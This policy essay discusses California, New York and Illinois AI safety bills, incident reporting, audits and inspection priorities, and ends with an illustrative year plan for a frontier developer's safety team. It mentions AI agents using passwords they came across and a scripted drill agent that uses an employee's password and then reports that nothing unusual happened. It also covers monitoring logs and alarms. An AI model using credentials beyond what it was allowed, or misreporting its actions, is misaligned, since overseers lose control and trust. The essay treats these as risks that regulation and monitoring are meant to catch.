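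AB 1, which is not yet law, would rewrite SB 53. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, chair of the Assembly's privacy committee, introduced it on 7 December. According to *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that strongly supports the bill, it would put independent evaluators inside the companies, strengthen enforcement and lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 operations. It would also extend the rules to more companies and to model development, according to *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026).

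Wider reporting raises a2, because the state now calls the developer about an agent's misbehaviour even if nobody is hurt. Staff would also use the developer's log and on-call rota every week if they had to report smaller incidents, whereas a log and rota built for disasters may sit unused for years. Researchers could then study the reported cases.

Reporting an incident doesn't ensure that anyone learns from it. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that OpenAI told the EU authorities about the Hugging Face attack, but EU rules don't require anyone outside the company to investigate. Officials would also have to separate serious reports from trivial ones. Ziosi and colleagues treat this as one of the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

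The more serious danger is that companies stop looking for problems. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies that admitted weak controls fared worse in court than those that claimed not to know. American aviation has a partial answer. Pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential system run by NASA generally avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. An AI law could similarly spare developers a fine for incidents they report on time, and impose heavy penalties for incidents that regulators discover some other way, such as from an evaluator who can read the logs.

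### Telling inspectors what to ask first

A regulator can also change the order in which its inspectors check duties without changing the duties, as the 2007 auditing standard did for company accounts. In its guidance, an AI regulator might tell inspectors to ask first which agents can reach the internet or other companies' systems, who reads the agents' logs, and what the agents did last month that nobody had asked for. Inspectors would check the training records last, if at all.

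This design reduces m, the amount of easily evidenced work a company feels obliged to do. With g at 0.5 and a2 at 1, cutting m from 1.33 to 0.8 raises hard safety work from 0.33 to 0.6. The company doesn't have to spend more, and lawmakers don't have to pass a new law.

Ranked guidance needs inspectors, because a company that expects no inspection has little reason to care which question the guidance ranks first. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from the advocacy group ARI, argues that the law gives the state no systematic way to verify compliance, so the state has to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

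Somebody also has to choose the ranking, and SB 813 doesn't. The bill covers whether an auditor can assess a system's risks and explain the measures it uses, but not which risks matter most. The agency must convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Those engineers are among the people who know most about how agents fail, but their employers would prefer inspectors to start with whatever the companies already do well. Incident reports could help correct this bias. If most reports in a year concerned agents using passwords they had come across, inspectors would have good grounds to start with that problem.

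Companies would also prepare for the published questions and neglect the rest, which is the original problem on a smaller scale. That may be acceptable if the questions are good. Regulators can limit this problem by revising the list every year and letting inspectors ask a few questions that aren't on it.

### The cost, and the risk of acting too early

These designs cost more than a filing duty. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI's proposal could protect established companies from smaller rivals if the rules eventually applied to those rivals. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025 while opposing state rules: "Large firms can absorb those costs; early-stage teams often cannot." The $500 million revenue threshold largely meets this objection for now, since a company above it can afford a few auditors. The objection grows stronger as lawmakers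 extend the rules to more companies.

An expensive audit also raises m in the multitask model. If the same few engineers have to answer the auditor's questions, the audit may take more time from research than a framework did. To limit this, SB 813 directs the agency to accept, where practicable, audits that a company has already had for similar requirements. Illinois would need to do the same in return.

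Rules can also lock in the wrong requirement. Ziosi and colleagues describe a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective policies and acting late leaves the public exposed. A statute written in 2024 would probably have focused on a model's replies to its users, and might have included little about 1,200 agents sharing a message board. This problem is worst for the required-result design, because it commits the law to one measure, and mildest for ranked guidance, because a regulator can change it in months.

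But waiting has a weakness, since most of the evidence that arrived in 2026 came from companies that chose to publish it. Requiring companies to report more incidents, or to let an evaluator read their logs, would commit the state to very little and make every later rule better informed. Of the five designs, this one has the strongest case for an early deadline.

### A year for one safety team

A company can rearrange its own work without waiting for better laws. Suppose a large frontier developer has a safety team of ten, or 120 months of staff time in 2027. It already has a framework for California. From 1 January 2027, it must report incidents to New York and Illinois within 72 hours, and it faces its first Illinois audit in 2028. This example uses made-up figures and real legal duties.

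| When | Work | Use for the law | Use for agent safety | Staff months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | Logs of every agent action, in a store that agents can't edit | Evidence for incident reports and the audit | Researchers can search for past misbehaviour | 15 |
| March | Escalation rules that go beyond the legal definitions | Quick decisions on what to report | Near misses reach the people who study them | 3 |
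| Every quarter | Unannounced incident drills | Practice for the 72-hour limit | Measures how quickly monitors notice an agent | 8 |
| April to June | Choosing an auditor and agreeing access rules | Illinois audit | Little | 6 |
| July to September | Review of the framework and of who is responsible for each control | Yearly review and the audit | Finds agents that nobody is responsible for | 10 |
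| October | Trial audit | Finds gaps before 2028 | An outsider checks whether the logs are complete | 8 |
| All year | Filings and risk summaries for the states | Required | Little | 10 |
| All year | Research on why agents break instructions | None | The main purpose | 60 |

About 44 of the 120 months go to work that serves both purposes. The team does the logging first because everything else depends on it and an auditor in January 2028 will want many months of records.

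In a drill, someone outside the team might have a scripted agent use an employee's password on a copy of a live server, then report that nothing unusual happened. The monitor raises an alarm after nine hours. The on-call engineer then takes 30 hours to work out which agent was responsible, because the log recorded the employee's account but not the agent's identity. In a real incident, if a 72-hour reporting deadline had started with the alarm, lawyers and managers would have 42 hours left to decide whether to report it. The team adds the agent's identity to the log that week. The next drill goes faster, and the researchers can now sort a year of password cases by agent.

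The plan is most likely to fail in the autumn. If the trial audit finds missing documents and managers lend three researchers to the compliance work until the end of December, the research loses nine of its 60 researcher-months. To prevent this, the manager could decide in January that nobody may borrow those researchers without the chief executive's agreement, and record the reason beside the task.

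A second California bill introduced on 7 December, SB 27, would go further by setting minimum spending on safety and security, according to Mowshowitz. A legal minimum would protect a safety team's total budget, but it would protect the team's research only if the law also defined what counts as safety. Otherwise a company could meet the minimum by hiring more people to prepare for audits.
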